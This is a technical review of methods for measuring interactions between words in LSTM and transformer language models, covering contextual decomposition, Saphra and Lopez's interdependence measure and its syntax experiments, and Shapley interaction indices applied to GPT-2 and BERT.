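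Jin and colleagues go a step further and ask for a contribution that doesn't depend on any other word in the sentence. They define the context-independent importance of a phrase $p$ as its average effect over all texts that contain it:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \;\big|\; p \subseteq x\,\bigr]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for a text $x$, and $x \setminus p$ is the same text with the phrase masked. Most long phrases are too rare for a direct average, so the researchers replaced up to 10 words around each phrase with samples from a language model, drawing 20 samples per phrase.

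They built two methods on this idea. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the phrase with padding in each sampled text and averages the change in the output. It needs no access to the gates and works with any model. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the CD procedure but changes the share of the inside part in each activation function:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\bigr]$$

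The average runs over the inputs $h$ that the activation function receives in the sampled texts. CD averages over only two cases, with and without the outside terms of the actual sentence.

The table gives the results for their LSTMs. Word scores are correlations with logistic regression coefficients, and phrase scores are correlations with human sentiment labels. "Phrase alone" means feeding the phrase to the network without a surrounding sentence, and "corpus average" replaces the sampled contexts with real ones from the training texts.

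| Method | SST-2, words | SST-2, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| Corpus average | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.909 | 0.766 |

SCD beats CD in every column, but the word test favours methods that average over contexts, because a logistic regression coefficient is a single value for all contexts. Consistent with this, the corpus average has the highest word correlation on all three datasets. It does less well on phrases because long phrases rarely occur in the training texts. None of the tests measures the interaction of a pair.

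Jin and colleagues exposed a weakness of the phrase-alone scores by training an LSTM on the original sentences and also on isolated words with reversed labels. The model was as accurate on sentences as before, but the correlations of the phrase-alone scores dropped to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while those of SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A network can therefore respond to a fragment quite differently from how it uses the same words in a sentence.

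The sampling methods don't completely remove the influence of the sentence, because words more than 10 positions away stay as they are and the language model uses them when it fills the gap. Replacing more words improved the correlations at first and then stopped helping. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that words rarely interact over long distances, though they add that the quality of the language model could also be limiting the correlations.

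A measure of interaction can legitimately depend on the other words in the sentence. The second difference does, and Jin and colleagues describe a version of their method that holds some of those words fixed. In "not very interesting", with "not" fixed, removing "interesting" or "very interesting" makes the score less negative, so both have negative contributions. The interaction between "very" and "interesting" is positive in this context. An average over all contexts would lose this information. A's contribution also depends on its partner B, and this is a more serious problem for DI because it changes which of their joint effects the residual contains.

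### Shapley shares absorb curvature

Averaging over all orders treats all terms alike, but in a two-word sentence without cross-terms, it also keeps DI from reflecting the flattening of the tanh. If A and B each add 0.5 to the cell state, each gets a share of 0.3808, less than the 0.4621 it would produce alone. DI is still zero, even though the second difference of the tanh is −0.163.

When no other words contribute, DI ignores the flattening of the tanh. One could reasonably call this a false negative, because the second word adds less when the first is present. The defence is that DI is meant to measure interactions between gates and content, and the flattening is a side effect of keeping the hidden state within bounds. But DI does not separate the two cleanly, because the flattening does affect it when other words contribute.

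The table shows what happens when they do. It assumes a cell state that is the sum of three equal contributions from A, B and the rest of the sentence, again without cross-terms. The figures come from applying the gate-share formula of Murdoch and colleagues to invented values. The residual is calculated before multiplication by the output gate.

| Each contribution | Second difference, rest absent | Second difference, rest present | Residual | DI |
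|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.028 | −0.044 | 0.0082 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | −0.163 | −0.156 | −0.0034 | 0.006 |
| 1 | −0.559 | −0.171 | −0.1939 | 0.324 |

As before, the residual is half the difference between the two second differences. With contributions of 0.5, the tanh bends about equally with and without the rest of the sentence, so the residual almost vanishes even though the interaction is about −0.16. With contributions of 1, the rest of the sentence pushes the tanh into its flat region, and DI becomes large. Doubling all contributions to 0.5 therefore lowers DI, while doubling them again to 1 raises it more than fiftyfold.

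DI can't measure redundancy between words. If "superb" and "wonderful" both push a unit towards its maximum, the second word adds little, which counts as an interaction under the second difference. But DI might be close to zero or fairly high, depending on how the rest of the sentence has already changed that unit.

The effect inside the gates depends on the version of CD. Murdoch and colleagues give the current word its own share, so if B is the current word and A came earlier, a gate has the same terms whether one or both words are in focus. The appendix equations in Saphra and Lopez merge the current word with the previous inside part when both are in focus, so the shares can change in the gates as well as in the tanh of the cell state.

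The procedure is usually called linearisation, which makes it sound more harmless than it is. Jumelet and colleagues avoid the term because the shares are still nonlinear functions of their inputs. For example, doubling a word's input doesn't double its share.

### How linear an LSTM has to be

If every gate were linear, none of these problems would arise, because each term's share would be its own value times a fixed slope, whatever the other terms were. In their April 2020 paper, Saphra and Lopez argued that LSTM dynamics are close to linear in natural settings, which lets CD split the hidden state with little error, and that their measure detects the slight nonlinearity that remains. For the claim that the dynamics are close to linear, they cited *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018).

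That source gives much weaker support than the citation suggests. Morcos and colleagues compared hidden states using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. Two sets are equivalent under CCA if one is an invertible linear transformation of the other. The researchers ran LSTM language models over 20 positions of text and compared the hidden states at each position with those at the last. With ordinary text, the similarity was low until late in the sequence, and they concluded that the hidden state varies nonlinearly when the inputs keep changing.

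They then fed the networks the same input 20 times in a row. The hidden states were highly similar when the repetition began after only a few different words, which suggested roughly linear dynamics, but much less similar when it began after many. The evidence for near-linearity therefore comes from an unnatural setting, in which a single word is repeated near the start of a text. The October version of Saphra and Lopez's paper no longer cites this work, but it still calls the nonlinearities slight.

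The experiment doesn't refute the premise either. In ordinary text, each new hidden state reflects words that the network hadn't read at the earlier position, so even a linear network that forgets some of its past would produce later states that no linear map could recover from the earlier ones. High similarity is also inconclusive. Morcos and colleagues built a toy recurrent network with a linear and a nonlinear part, and its states still had high CCA similarity when they scaled the nonlinear part up by a factor of 100.

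CD assumes that a word's share is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend much on the surrounding words. Its parts add up even without linearity, because Shapley shares sum to the total for any function. A direct test of stability would keep the words in focus fixed, vary the others and measure how much the inside part changes. In the one-unit LSTM, the change was 22% for a single outside word, but a result from a toy network doesn't establish the typical size in a trained model.

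The more two words depart from additivity, the higher their DI, but strong curvature also makes their separate contributions less well defined. The score is therefore most reliable for pairs that hardly interact, although the high-scoring pairs are of most interest.

Using DI only to rank pairs or compare group averages would not solve this problem, because the errors from the tanh don't inflate every residual by the same factor. The pair with contributions of 1 in the table has a DI of 0.324 without any interaction at the gates, while A and B in the one-unit LSTM have a DI of 0.137 that comes from a forget gate. A ranking would put the first pair higher, even though only the second has the kind of interaction CD was designed to find.

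Averages over many pairs are safer if the groups are similar in everything that affects these errors, such as the distance between the words, the amount of text before them and the size of their contributions. Otherwise, a difference in mean DI between two groups could reflect the range in which their tanh functions operate. Recomputing the scores with sampled outside words, as in SCD, would show whether the groups stay in the same order.

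### No parse tree in the calculation

DI has a clear advantage for research on grammar because its formula contains no syntax tree, so A and B don't have to be neighbours or form a phrase. Hanjie Chen and colleagues published another method in the same year, but Saphra and Lopez rejected it because it assumes an underlying hierarchy, which made it unsuitable for testing whether the network has one.

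Jin and colleagues, for instance, obtain their hierarchies in two ways. For the movie reviews, they score each phrase in the parse tree that comes with the dataset. For TACRED, which has no parse trees, they group words into larger phrases by clustering the scores. With clustering, they found the pattern "a sister" followed by a person's name as evidence for the sibling relation. Both methods help show how a prediction builds up, but the first takes its phrases from linguists, and the second can produce a hierarchy even for a network that only adds up the contributions of individual words.

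DI can also make more comparisons than a method that follows a binary tree. A binary tree for a six-word sentence has five points where two parts join, while DI can score all 15 word pairs. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the words "student" and "trick" are adjacent but belong to different phrases. They are three links apart in the dependency parse, connected through "asked" and "questions". A method that follows the parse would never compare them directly, so it couldn't reveal a strong interaction between them. DI can, and high scores for many such pairs would count against the idea that the network follows syntax.

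DI also differs from structural probes, which learn extra parameters to predict a syntax tree from a network's hidden states. These probes are trained on parsed sentences, so some of the structure they find may come from that training. Saphra and Lopez point out that DI has no parameters to learn. Researchers use parses only afterwards, to compare DI scores with syntactic distance, and they may find no relationship.

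## Interaction, syntax and learning in LSTM language models

Saphra and Lopez made this comparison in 2020. In a small English language model, they found that words close together in the parse mostly had a higher DI, meaning that their joint contribution differed more from the sum of their separate contributions. They then trained other LSTMs on artificial text to see how such a pattern could develop, and concluded that LSTMs learn long relations by building on short ones they have already learned.

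An LSTM has no component for syntax, unlike networks such as the recurrent neural network grammar, which merges each finished phrase into a single unit before continuing. An LSTM updates its state word by word, so if words interact most strongly with their grammatical neighbours, the model must have learned this from its training text. Saphra and Lopez call such a model an implicit syntactic language model.

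### Word pairs in English

The English model had one layer of 400 hidden units and was trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran it on English-EWT, a treebank of web text with a dependency parse for every sentence. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", they expected "questions" to interact mainly with "asked", the verb it depends on, and less with "the student".

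Averaged over all pairs, DI fell as the words got further apart in the sentence. We can learn little about grammar from this alone, because forgetting lowers DI with distance even in the one-unit LSTM. Grammatically related words also tend to be close together, so forgetting alone would make DI fall with syntactic distance too. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs that were the same number of positions apart.

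That still leaves plenty to compare. Four pairs in the example sentence are two positions apart, and each has a different syntactic distance:

| Pair | Links between the words |
|---|---|
| "asked", "student" | 1 |
| "student", "questions" | 2 |
| "Socrates", "the" | 3 |
| "the", "trick" | 4 |

If syntax matters, "asked" and "student" should have the highest DI of the four pairs, and "the" and "trick" the lowest. But both distant pairs contain "the". Determiners usually sit at the end of a branch in the parse, which adds a link to almost every path that starts from them. They also make the following text easier to predict, because a noun nearly always comes soon after "the", whereas adjectives appear in many constructions. If the researchers had pooled all words, a peculiarity of "the" could have looked like an effect of syntax.

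Saphra and Lopez found no clear correlation between DI and the frequency of single words in English, but phrase frequency and predictability do affect it. To control for this, they separated closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions, from open-class words, such as nouns and adjectives. (A language often gains new open-class words but rarely new closed-class ones.)

At a fixed word distance, DI generally fell as syntactic distance grew, in both word classes. The trend was clearer for words further apart. Saphra and Lopez suggest that nearby words also influence each other in non-syntactic ways, such as priming, and that these influences fade with distance.

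They plotted a mean only if at least 100 pairs contributed to it, since a mean over a handful of pairs would be mostly noise. But 100 pairs aren't enough to offset an extreme score. If 99 of them have a DI of 0.3 and one has a DI of 41, the mean is 0.71. The pairs also aren't independent. A 20-word sentence contains 18 pairs that are two positions apart, and many of them share a word.

The evidence for the trend consists of these plotted means. Saphra and Lopez report no test statistic, so readers must judge the strength and reliability of the decline from the curves. They also didn't include an untrained network or a second language. An untrained LSTM forgets like a trained one but has learned nothing about English. If its DI also fell with syntactic distance at a fixed word distance, the trend would have to come from the measure itself or from the way English sentences are laid out. Saphra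 and Lopez acknowledge the second possibility, since English syntax favours right-branching, in which phrases mostly grow to the right of their main word. They suggest repeating the analysis in languages with other word orders.

The text before a pair could also contribute to the trend. Two words can be eight links apart only in a sentence of at least nine words, so the most distant pairs come from longer sentences and probably have more text before them on average. This preceding text can change DI through the tanh.

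Phrase frequency is harder to rule out. An adjective and its noun, as in "trick questions", are more likely to form a familiar combination than two words from different phrases, and familiar combinations had a higher DI in the artificial experiments. Dividing words into two classes removes only a small part of this difference. Matching the pairs by how often they occur together would be a better control. Without it, the results can't rule out that the network is responding to familiar word combinations that happen to be grammatical units.

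In her thesis, which renames the measure Semantic Interdependence Summary, Saphra suggests examining coreference as well. Two words corefer if they refer to the same person or thing, as "Socrates" and "he" might. Such words can be far apart in the parse, so comparing DI with both the parse and coreference could show which the model relies on more. Later researchers looked for the syntactic trend in GPT-2 and BERT by removing words from the input.

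### An artificial "either ... or"

Studying a trained network doesn't show how it came to have these interactions. Saphra and Lopez had earlier found that LSTMs learn properties that depend mostly on nearby words, such as part of speech, well before they learn a document's topic. Saphra writes that this left open whether LSTMs learn bottom-up, depending on short patterns to build long ones, or merely learn the short ones first.

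Their example is "Either Socrates is mortal or not". The word "either" makes "or" likely, but only after the clause in between is complete. A network that learns bottom-up would first learn to represent clauses such as "Socrates is mortal", then learn how "either" and "or" relate around them. Another network might link the two words directly, whatever stands between them, and would handle "Either slithy toves gyre or not" just as well.

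Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing this because long relations are rarer and less consistent than short ones, so the network would learn them later even if it learned every relation separately. Saphra and Lopez therefore generated a corpus of one million tokens, drawn uniformly at random from 1,000 word types. They inserted 1,000 instances of a rule, each consisting of an opening symbol, a span of $k$ words and a closing symbol. The opening and closing symbols correspond to "either" and "or", and neither symbol occurs outside the rule.

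The spans came from a list of 100 random phrases, so each phrase appeared 10 times inside the rule. In one training set, the phrases were unfamiliar because they appeared elsewhere only by chance. In the other, the researchers scattered 1,000 copies of each phrase through the rest of the corpus so that the network could memorise them.

| | Unfamiliar spans | Familiar spans |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each span inside the rule | 10 | 10 |
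| Copies of each span elsewhere | by chance only | 1,000 |
| Closing symbol follows the span | 10 of 10 times | 10 of 1,010 times (1%) |
| Closing symbol follows opening symbol and span | always | always |

According to the paper, a span of more than one word is unlikely to recur by chance, but this isn't quite right for two words. With a million possible pairs and about a million positions, each pair should appear about once by chance. For three words, the expected number is 0.001. Both numbers are negligible next to 1,000 deliberate copies.

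The networks had one layer of 200 units, half as many as the English model had. The researchers kept the learning rate at 1, clipped gradients at 0.25, and left out momentum and weight decay because both slowed learning of the rule. They used two test sets, one with the 100 spans from training and one with new random spans.

### Faster learning, worse generalisation

The model with familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner on the spans from training, but never learned to predict it on new spans. Saphra and Lopez had already concluded from such experiments, in the April abstract, that high interdependence can hurt generalisation.

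The result also bears on curriculum learning, which trains a model on simple material before complex material. When the model had learned the short spans well, it learned the long rule faster but applied it less widely. Saphra and Lopez therefore doubt that length or syntactic depth is a good basis for choosing what to train a model on first.

The researchers tested whether the network that failed on new spans had still learned anything about the opening symbol itself. They ran CD on these spans with only the opening symbol in focus, and used the softmax to convert the inside part into a probability for the closing symbol. This measure leaves out interactions with the span. It showed that both models had learned to associate the two symbols, and that the one with familiar spans had done so earlier, even though its full predictions on the same text were poor.

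A further experiment by Saphra and Lopez makes it less likely that an inside part favours the closing symbol by default, for example because it includes something from the intercepts. They varied the length of the span and the number of rule instances, and examined the models after 40 passes through the corpus. With only the span in focus, the closing symbol had an extremely low probability, so CD doesn't attribute the prediction to just any part of the text. The experiment also showed that the network needs more examples to learn the rule when the span is longer.

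For spans of eight words, the researchers then put the opening symbol in focus and added the words of the span one at a time. In the model with unfamiliar spans, the opening symbol alone gave the closing symbol a high probability. In the model with familiar spans, the probability rose substantially with each added word until the end of the span. A closing symbol follows the familiar span in only 1% of cases, so the span can't have caused this rise by itself, and the model must be combining it with the opening symbol.

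The model with familiar spans learns the direct association earlier but depends on it less. This can happen if the association appears early but never becomes strong enough for the model to make the prediction without the span.

DI between the opening symbol and the whole span supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured it on the spans from training, at the last word of each span, where the network predicts the closing symbol. DI was substantially higher with familiar spans and kept rising throughout training.

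Timing could explain why the models differ. The opening symbol signals that a closing symbol will follow, but the network must also predict when. With unfamiliar spans, it can do little except count $k$ words, but with familiar spans it can use the end of a phrase as a cue. Its prediction of the closing symbol then depends on the opening symbol and the phrase together, and fails on a new span because the network cannot detect where the span ends. Relying on the end of a phrase would resemble the English case, in which "or" becomes likely once the clause after "either" is complete.

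### Building on short spans or memorising whole sequences

Saphra and Lopez conclude that the network uses familiar spans as scaffolding. It learns a long-range relation sooner when it has already learned the span, but what it learns depends on an interaction with that span, so it handles the relation less well without it. In their view, this is why a trained LSTM composes sentences hierarchically.

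They consider a simpler explanation for the failure on new spans. The network could have memorised the opening symbol, the span and the closing symbol as one long sequence. They reply that the opening symbol's own contribution predicts the closing symbol even when the span is new.

This reply rules out pure memorisation only if we trust how CD splits the hidden state. The isolated probability comes from part of that state, and the full network doesn't make the prediction when given the same text. The high DI doesn't help decide whether the sequence was memorised, because a memorised sequence should also have a high DI.

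A different test set could distinguish between the two explanations. In the existing test sets, the network has either seen a span inside the rule or never seen it at all. Suppose instead that it had memorised 100 phrases but had seen only 50 of them between an opening and a closing symbol. It should predict the closing symbol after the other 50 if it builds the rule on top of familiar phrases, but not if it memorises whole sequences.

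### Smaller gradients through familiar spans

The faster learning has another possible cause, which Saphra and Lopez raise themselves. To learn the rule, the network has to pass the error at the closing symbol back through the span to the opening symbol. For a simple recurrent network, write $J_s$ for the derivative of the hidden state at step $s$ with respect to the one before it, and $u_t$ for the gradient of the error at step $t$ with respect to the hidden state at that step. The gradient of the same error $k$ steps earlier is then

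$$u_{t-k} = u_t \, J_t \, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t-k+1}$$

Each factor $J_s$ measures how strongly one hidden state depends on the one before. After eight steps, 43% of the signal would remain if every factor were 0.9, but only 6% if every factor were 0.7.

However, the network has to predict every word of the span as well as the closing symbol, and in an unfamiliar span it mostly gets the words wrong. These errors produce large gradients that can dominate the update and delay learning the rule. In a familiar span the errors are small, so the closing symbol has more influence on the update. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that gradients are smaller in familiar spans, and they concede that this could explain the faster learning without any composition.

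Vanishing gradients in a familiar span could also hinder learning. As the researchers note, they can limit how much information travels across the span, and the opening symbol would then receive a weaker signal. The faster learning suggests that this effect is smaller than the one that helps learning, but the experiment doesn't measure the two separately.

Because the speed of learning is ambiguous, the case for bottom-up learning rests on DI. The gradient explanation does not obviously explain why the opening symbol and the span interact so strongly in the trained network. But DI can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. A network that has memorised a phrase may hold larger values in its cell state while reading it, and the flattening of the tanh would then affect the score. One could test this by replacing the opening symbol with an ordinary word and measuring its DI with the same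 familiar spans. If DI rose as much during training, the increase seen with the opening symbol would have little to do with the rule.

The order of events is another test. Saphra and Lopez expect that a network without a bottom-up bias would first link the two symbols directly, and might depend on the span later. Some of their results fit this alternative rather well, since the opening symbol's own contribution appears early and DI keeps growing. But such a network should at some stage predict the closing symbol after new spans too, and the model with familiar spans never did. This is probably the strongest evidence against the alternative, and it doesn't depend on CD because it comes from the model's ordinary predictions.

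### From random phrases to language

The two training sets differ in more than how familiar the spans inside the rule are. One includes 1,000 extra copies of each of 100 eight-word phrases, or 800,000 words of copies. In the paper's printed sample, the copies replace random words instead of lengthening the text. If the full corpus does the same, about four fifths of it consists of phrases that the network can memorise, while the other corpus is almost entirely noise. Any benefit of training on more predictable text would then look like a benefit of knowing the span.

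A third training set with just as many repeated phrases, but different ones from those inside the rule, would remove this problem. If the model still learned the rule faster than it did from the noisy corpus, general predictability would explain at least part of the advantage.

Saphra writes in her thesis that the work presents no causal evidence that short phrases explain why LSTMs learn parts of speech before topics. To support that claim, researchers would have to interfere with the network's use of familiar phrases and observe whether the order of learning changes. The artificial experiment manipulates familiarity, but its corpus has neither parts of speech nor topics.

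There is another reason the results may not apply to real language. Saphra and Lopez point out that their familiar spans are predictable only because the network has memorised them. A clause such as "Socrates is mortal" can be easy to process even if the network has never seen it because, unlike a new random span, it follows a common pattern. A network that builds "either ... or" on top of a type of clause could therefore apply it to countless new sentences, so the failure to generalise may be much less severe in language. The researchers propose testing this with carefully selected natural text.

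### The order of learning in later models

Research on other networks supports the idea that models usually learn short patterns first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) analysed more than 1,400 language model checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. In every model examined, predictions came to follow the statistics of longer and longer word sequences during training. This is good evidence for the order of learning, but a model could produce the same order by learning each length separately.

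The order may come from the data as much as from the network. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, cite the LSTM finding and offer an explanation for it. They generate text from a random grammar with several levels, in which each hidden symbol expands into a short string of symbols on the level below. Words that share a parent on a low level correlate strongly, while words connected only through a higher level correlate weakly. In a small training set, random variation hides the weak correlations. To detect those at level $\ell$, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

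$$v\,m^{2\ell-1}$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols per level and $m$ the number of ways to expand each symbol. With $m = 8$, every further level requires 64 times as many examples. If each symbol expands into two, a further level also doubles the range of the correlations.

Transformers and convolutional networks improved in steps near the predicted training set sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also found that, on Wikipedia articles and Shakespeare's plays, the benefit of more training data levels off at a point that depends on how much context the model receives, as their theory predicts.

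This theory can't explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar spans in the LSTM experiment, because the opening symbol in that experiment always predicts the closing symbol, however long the span is. Longer spans still needed more examples, so distance makes learning harder for an LSTM even when the correlation is perfect.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, come closer to bottom-up learning in the strict sense. They study grammars whose symbols can expand into two or three others, so the learner must also work out where each phrase begins and ends. Their algorithm groups neighbouring words by how they correlate with a label for the whole sentence, treats each group as a new symbol and repeats this one level up, so each level depends on the one below. Convolutional networks and transformers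 needed about as many examples as the algorithm predicts, which is indirect evidence that they learn in a similar way. However, these networks classified whole sentences, and they had many layers that could naturally correspond to the levels of the grammar, whereas the LSTMs of Saphra and Lopez had only one layer.

Other results don't fit a strict sequence from small structures to large ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that transformers learned grammar levels closer to the words faster, but kept improving on them while learning deeper levels. Learning larger structures may therefore help a network refine smaller ones, which is the reverse of scaffolding.

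In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) found even less of a sequence in learning. They trained small transformers on artificial grammars made up of smaller grammars and tracked the error on each part. The models improved on all parts in parallel instead of mastering the simple ones first. They also proved that a language model's total error is a sum of the errors on the parts, so nothing in the task prevents parallel learning. They contrast this parallel learning with the steps that Cagnetta and Wyart observed, noting that those networks predicted only the last word of each text and were trained on grammars without recursion.

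Parallel progress is compatible with the scaffolding hypothesis, because a network could still build long relations on short ones while both are improving. But it shows that a network needn't master short relations before it starts learning long ones. Schulz and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work, so it is unclear whether LSTMs would behave the same way.

The same researchers ran an experiment similar to the one with familiar spans, training transformers first on one part of a grammar and then on all of it. The total number of passes was the same as for models trained on the full grammar from the start. Training on one part first could lower the final error in two-layer models, even though they spent less time on the full grammar, but this benefit disappeared in four-layer models. Learning the parts first may therefore matter most when a network is small relative to its task, and the LSTMs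 that learned the artificial rule had only 200 units.

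## Measuring interaction by removing words

Another way to measure the interaction between two words uses only the model's outputs. It runs the model on the original sentence and on versions with either or both words replaced by a baseline, then computes the second difference of the outputs. The same procedure works for an LSTM, a transformer or a speech model, whereas CD requires access to a network's gates and new rules for every design.

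### Averaging over the rest of the sentence

The second difference of words $i$ and $j$, $\delta_{ij}(T)$, depends on the set $T$ of other words that are present. The simplest choice is to keep all of them, which takes four runs per pair. However, this can miss an interaction that another word masks. If a review already contains "masterpiece", the sentiment score may be so high that "not bad" can hardly change it. Interaction indices therefore average the second difference over many choices of $T$. For a pair in a sentence of $n$ words, three common indices are:

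$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Shapley interaction:} \quad & \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{ij}(T) \\
\text{Shapley-Taylor:} \quad & \sum_{T} \frac{2\,|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\;\delta_{ij}(T) \\
\text{Faith-Shap:} \quad & \sum_{T} \frac{6\,(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\;\delta_{ij}(T)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each sum runs over all subsets $T$ of the other $n-2$ words, and the weights in each formula add up to 1. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999, and Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in 2019. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed the third index and compared it with the other two.

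The weights of the two older indices correspond to random orders of the words. For the Shapley interaction index, glue the two words together, shuffle the sentence and let $T$ be the words before the glued pair. For the Shapley-Taylor index, shuffle all words separately and let $T$ be the words before whichever of the two comes first, so $T$ tends to be smaller. Faith-Shap favours sets of medium size. In a sentence of 20 words, the total weight on sets of a given size is:

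| Other words present | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| 9 of 18 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| All 18 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

If there are only two words, $T$ can only be empty, and all three indices equal the plain second difference.

All three satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which carry over from single words to pairs. They differ in efficiency, which for pairs requires the scores of all words and all pairs to add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. The Shapley interaction index doesn't satisfy this because its scores for single words are the Shapley values, which already add up to the full amount without the pair scores. In the "not bad" example, the words get 2 and 0 and the pair gets 6, a total of 8 for an output of 2. The index instead satisfies a recursive axiom: the score of a pair is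 the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent.

The Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency by giving each single word only its effect in an otherwise empty sentence, here −1 and −3. The pair again gets 6, so the values sum to 2. The index assigns any interaction among three or more words to the pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that this neglects how single words act in larger groups and attributes too much to the pairs.

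Faith-Shap approaches the problem as a regression. It looks for scores $e$ whose sums come as close as possible to the model's output on every subset $S$ of the sentence:

$$v(S) \approx e_\emptyset + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij}$$

The fit must be exact for the empty sentence and the full sentence, which guarantees efficiency. For the other subsets, it minimises a weighted squared error, using the weights that give ordinary Shapley values when there are no pair terms. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index of this kind satisfies all four axioms.

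An interaction among three words shows the difference. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "piece", "of" and "cake" are all present and 0 otherwise. The formulas give:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.333 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.167 | 0.5 | 1 |

No pair affects the output here without the third word, yet every index gives the pairs a positive score. Faith-Shap's scores predict the output to within 0.167 on every subset, while the Shapley-Taylor scores are off by 0.333 whenever exactly two words are present. Faith-Shap's better fit depends on negative scores for single words, even though adding a word never lowers the output.

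The choice of index can even change the sign of a pair score. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1, so we would expect a pair interaction of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1. When nobody else is present, a second person makes the task possible, and the second difference is 1.9. The Shapley-Taylor index puts 18% of its weight on this case.

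### The one-unit LSTM with blanks

With two words, the choice of interaction index doesn't matter, so the one-unit LSTM allows a direct comparison between word removal and CD. Removing a word means replacing it with a blank whose input is 0. If B is blank, the network writes 0.5568 at A, keeps half of it at the blank and ends with 0.2784 in memory. If A is blank, the memory is still empty when B arrives, and the network writes 0.5568.

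| Words present | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9638 | 0.3730 |
| A only | 0.2784 | 0.1357 |
| B only | 0.5568 | 0.2528 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Second difference | 0.1286 | −0.0155 |

Word removal and CD give exactly the same interaction in the cell state, 0.1286, because a blank leaves the forget gate at 0.5, which is also the share that CD assigns to the gate's intercept. They differ only after the tanh, where CD gives +0.0510 and word removal gives −0.0155.

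CD attributes the flattening of the tanh to the separate words. Word removal instead counts it as part of the interaction, where it outweighs the gain from the memory that B preserves.

The sign of the removal score therefore depends on the size of the inputs. If A and B enter as 0.5 instead of 1, the tanh stays closer to a straight line, and the interaction becomes +0.0064 (CD gives +0.0166). B holds the forget gate open in both cases. A researcher studying how the network's output responds to the two words should count the tanh's flattening, but someone looking for gating could misread the negative score as evidence that B suppresses A.

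### Syntax in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, applied word removal to two transformers: GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens. (Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads.) The sentences came from WikiText-2, cut to 20 tokens. For tokens A and B, the score is

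$$\text{STII}_{A,B} = \frac{\lVert \phi(\emptyset) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(\emptyset) \rVert_2}$$

where the output is the vector of probabilities for all tokens in the vocabulary. The abbreviation stands for Shapley-Taylor interaction index, but the paper leaves open whether the score really is one. It defines $\phi(A)$ as the average effect of adding A to subsets of the other tokens. With this definition, $\phi(\emptyset)$ would always be zero, since adding nothing changes nothing, and the formula would divide by zero. The paper also describes the denominator as the length of the output with no tokens removed. If $\phi(A)$ is correspondingly the output with A removed, the formula is a single second difference with all other tokens present. Yet the text says that the researchers approximated a weighted average over subsets by sampling random orders.

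The two readings can give very different results. In a 20-token sentence, the single second difference uses only the case where all the other tokens are present, but that case gets just 0.5% of the weight in a Shapley-Taylor index. The printed weights don't settle which reading is correct either, because they equal the number of subsets of a given size, whereas a Shapley average divides by that number.

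Like DI, the score takes the length of a vector, so it has no sign. Random errors in a signed score tend to cancel over many pairs, but even a vector of pure noise has a positive length. If the researchers sampled subsets, part of every score could be noise, and pairs with noisier estimates would appear to interact more.

The denominator is the length of a probability vector, which is 1 if the model is certain of one token and 0.1 if it spreads its probability evenly over 100. The same residual therefore gives a score ten times as high in the second case. Pairs that appear where the next token is hard to predict could have higher scores for this reason alone.

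Singhvi and colleagues controlled for the distance between the two tokens, as in the LSTM study, and for the distance from the pair to the token that the model is predicting. DI did not need the second control because it always uses the hidden state at the later word, but here the predicted token could be several tokens away. Average scores fell steadily as either distance grew, from roughly 0.6 to 0.5 in GPT-2 and from just under 0.3 to about 0.2 in BERT. The researchers conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, whose separate effects add up.

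To test for an effect of syntax, they grouped the pairs by both distances and computed the rank correlation between score and syntactic distance within each group. A negative correlation means that grammatically close tokens interact more. They reported only groups where the correlation was statistically significant and some pairs at that distance had a direct grammatical relation.

| Model | Reported correlations | Range |
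|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15, all negative | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| BERT | 5 negative, 5 positive | −0.09 to 0.04 |

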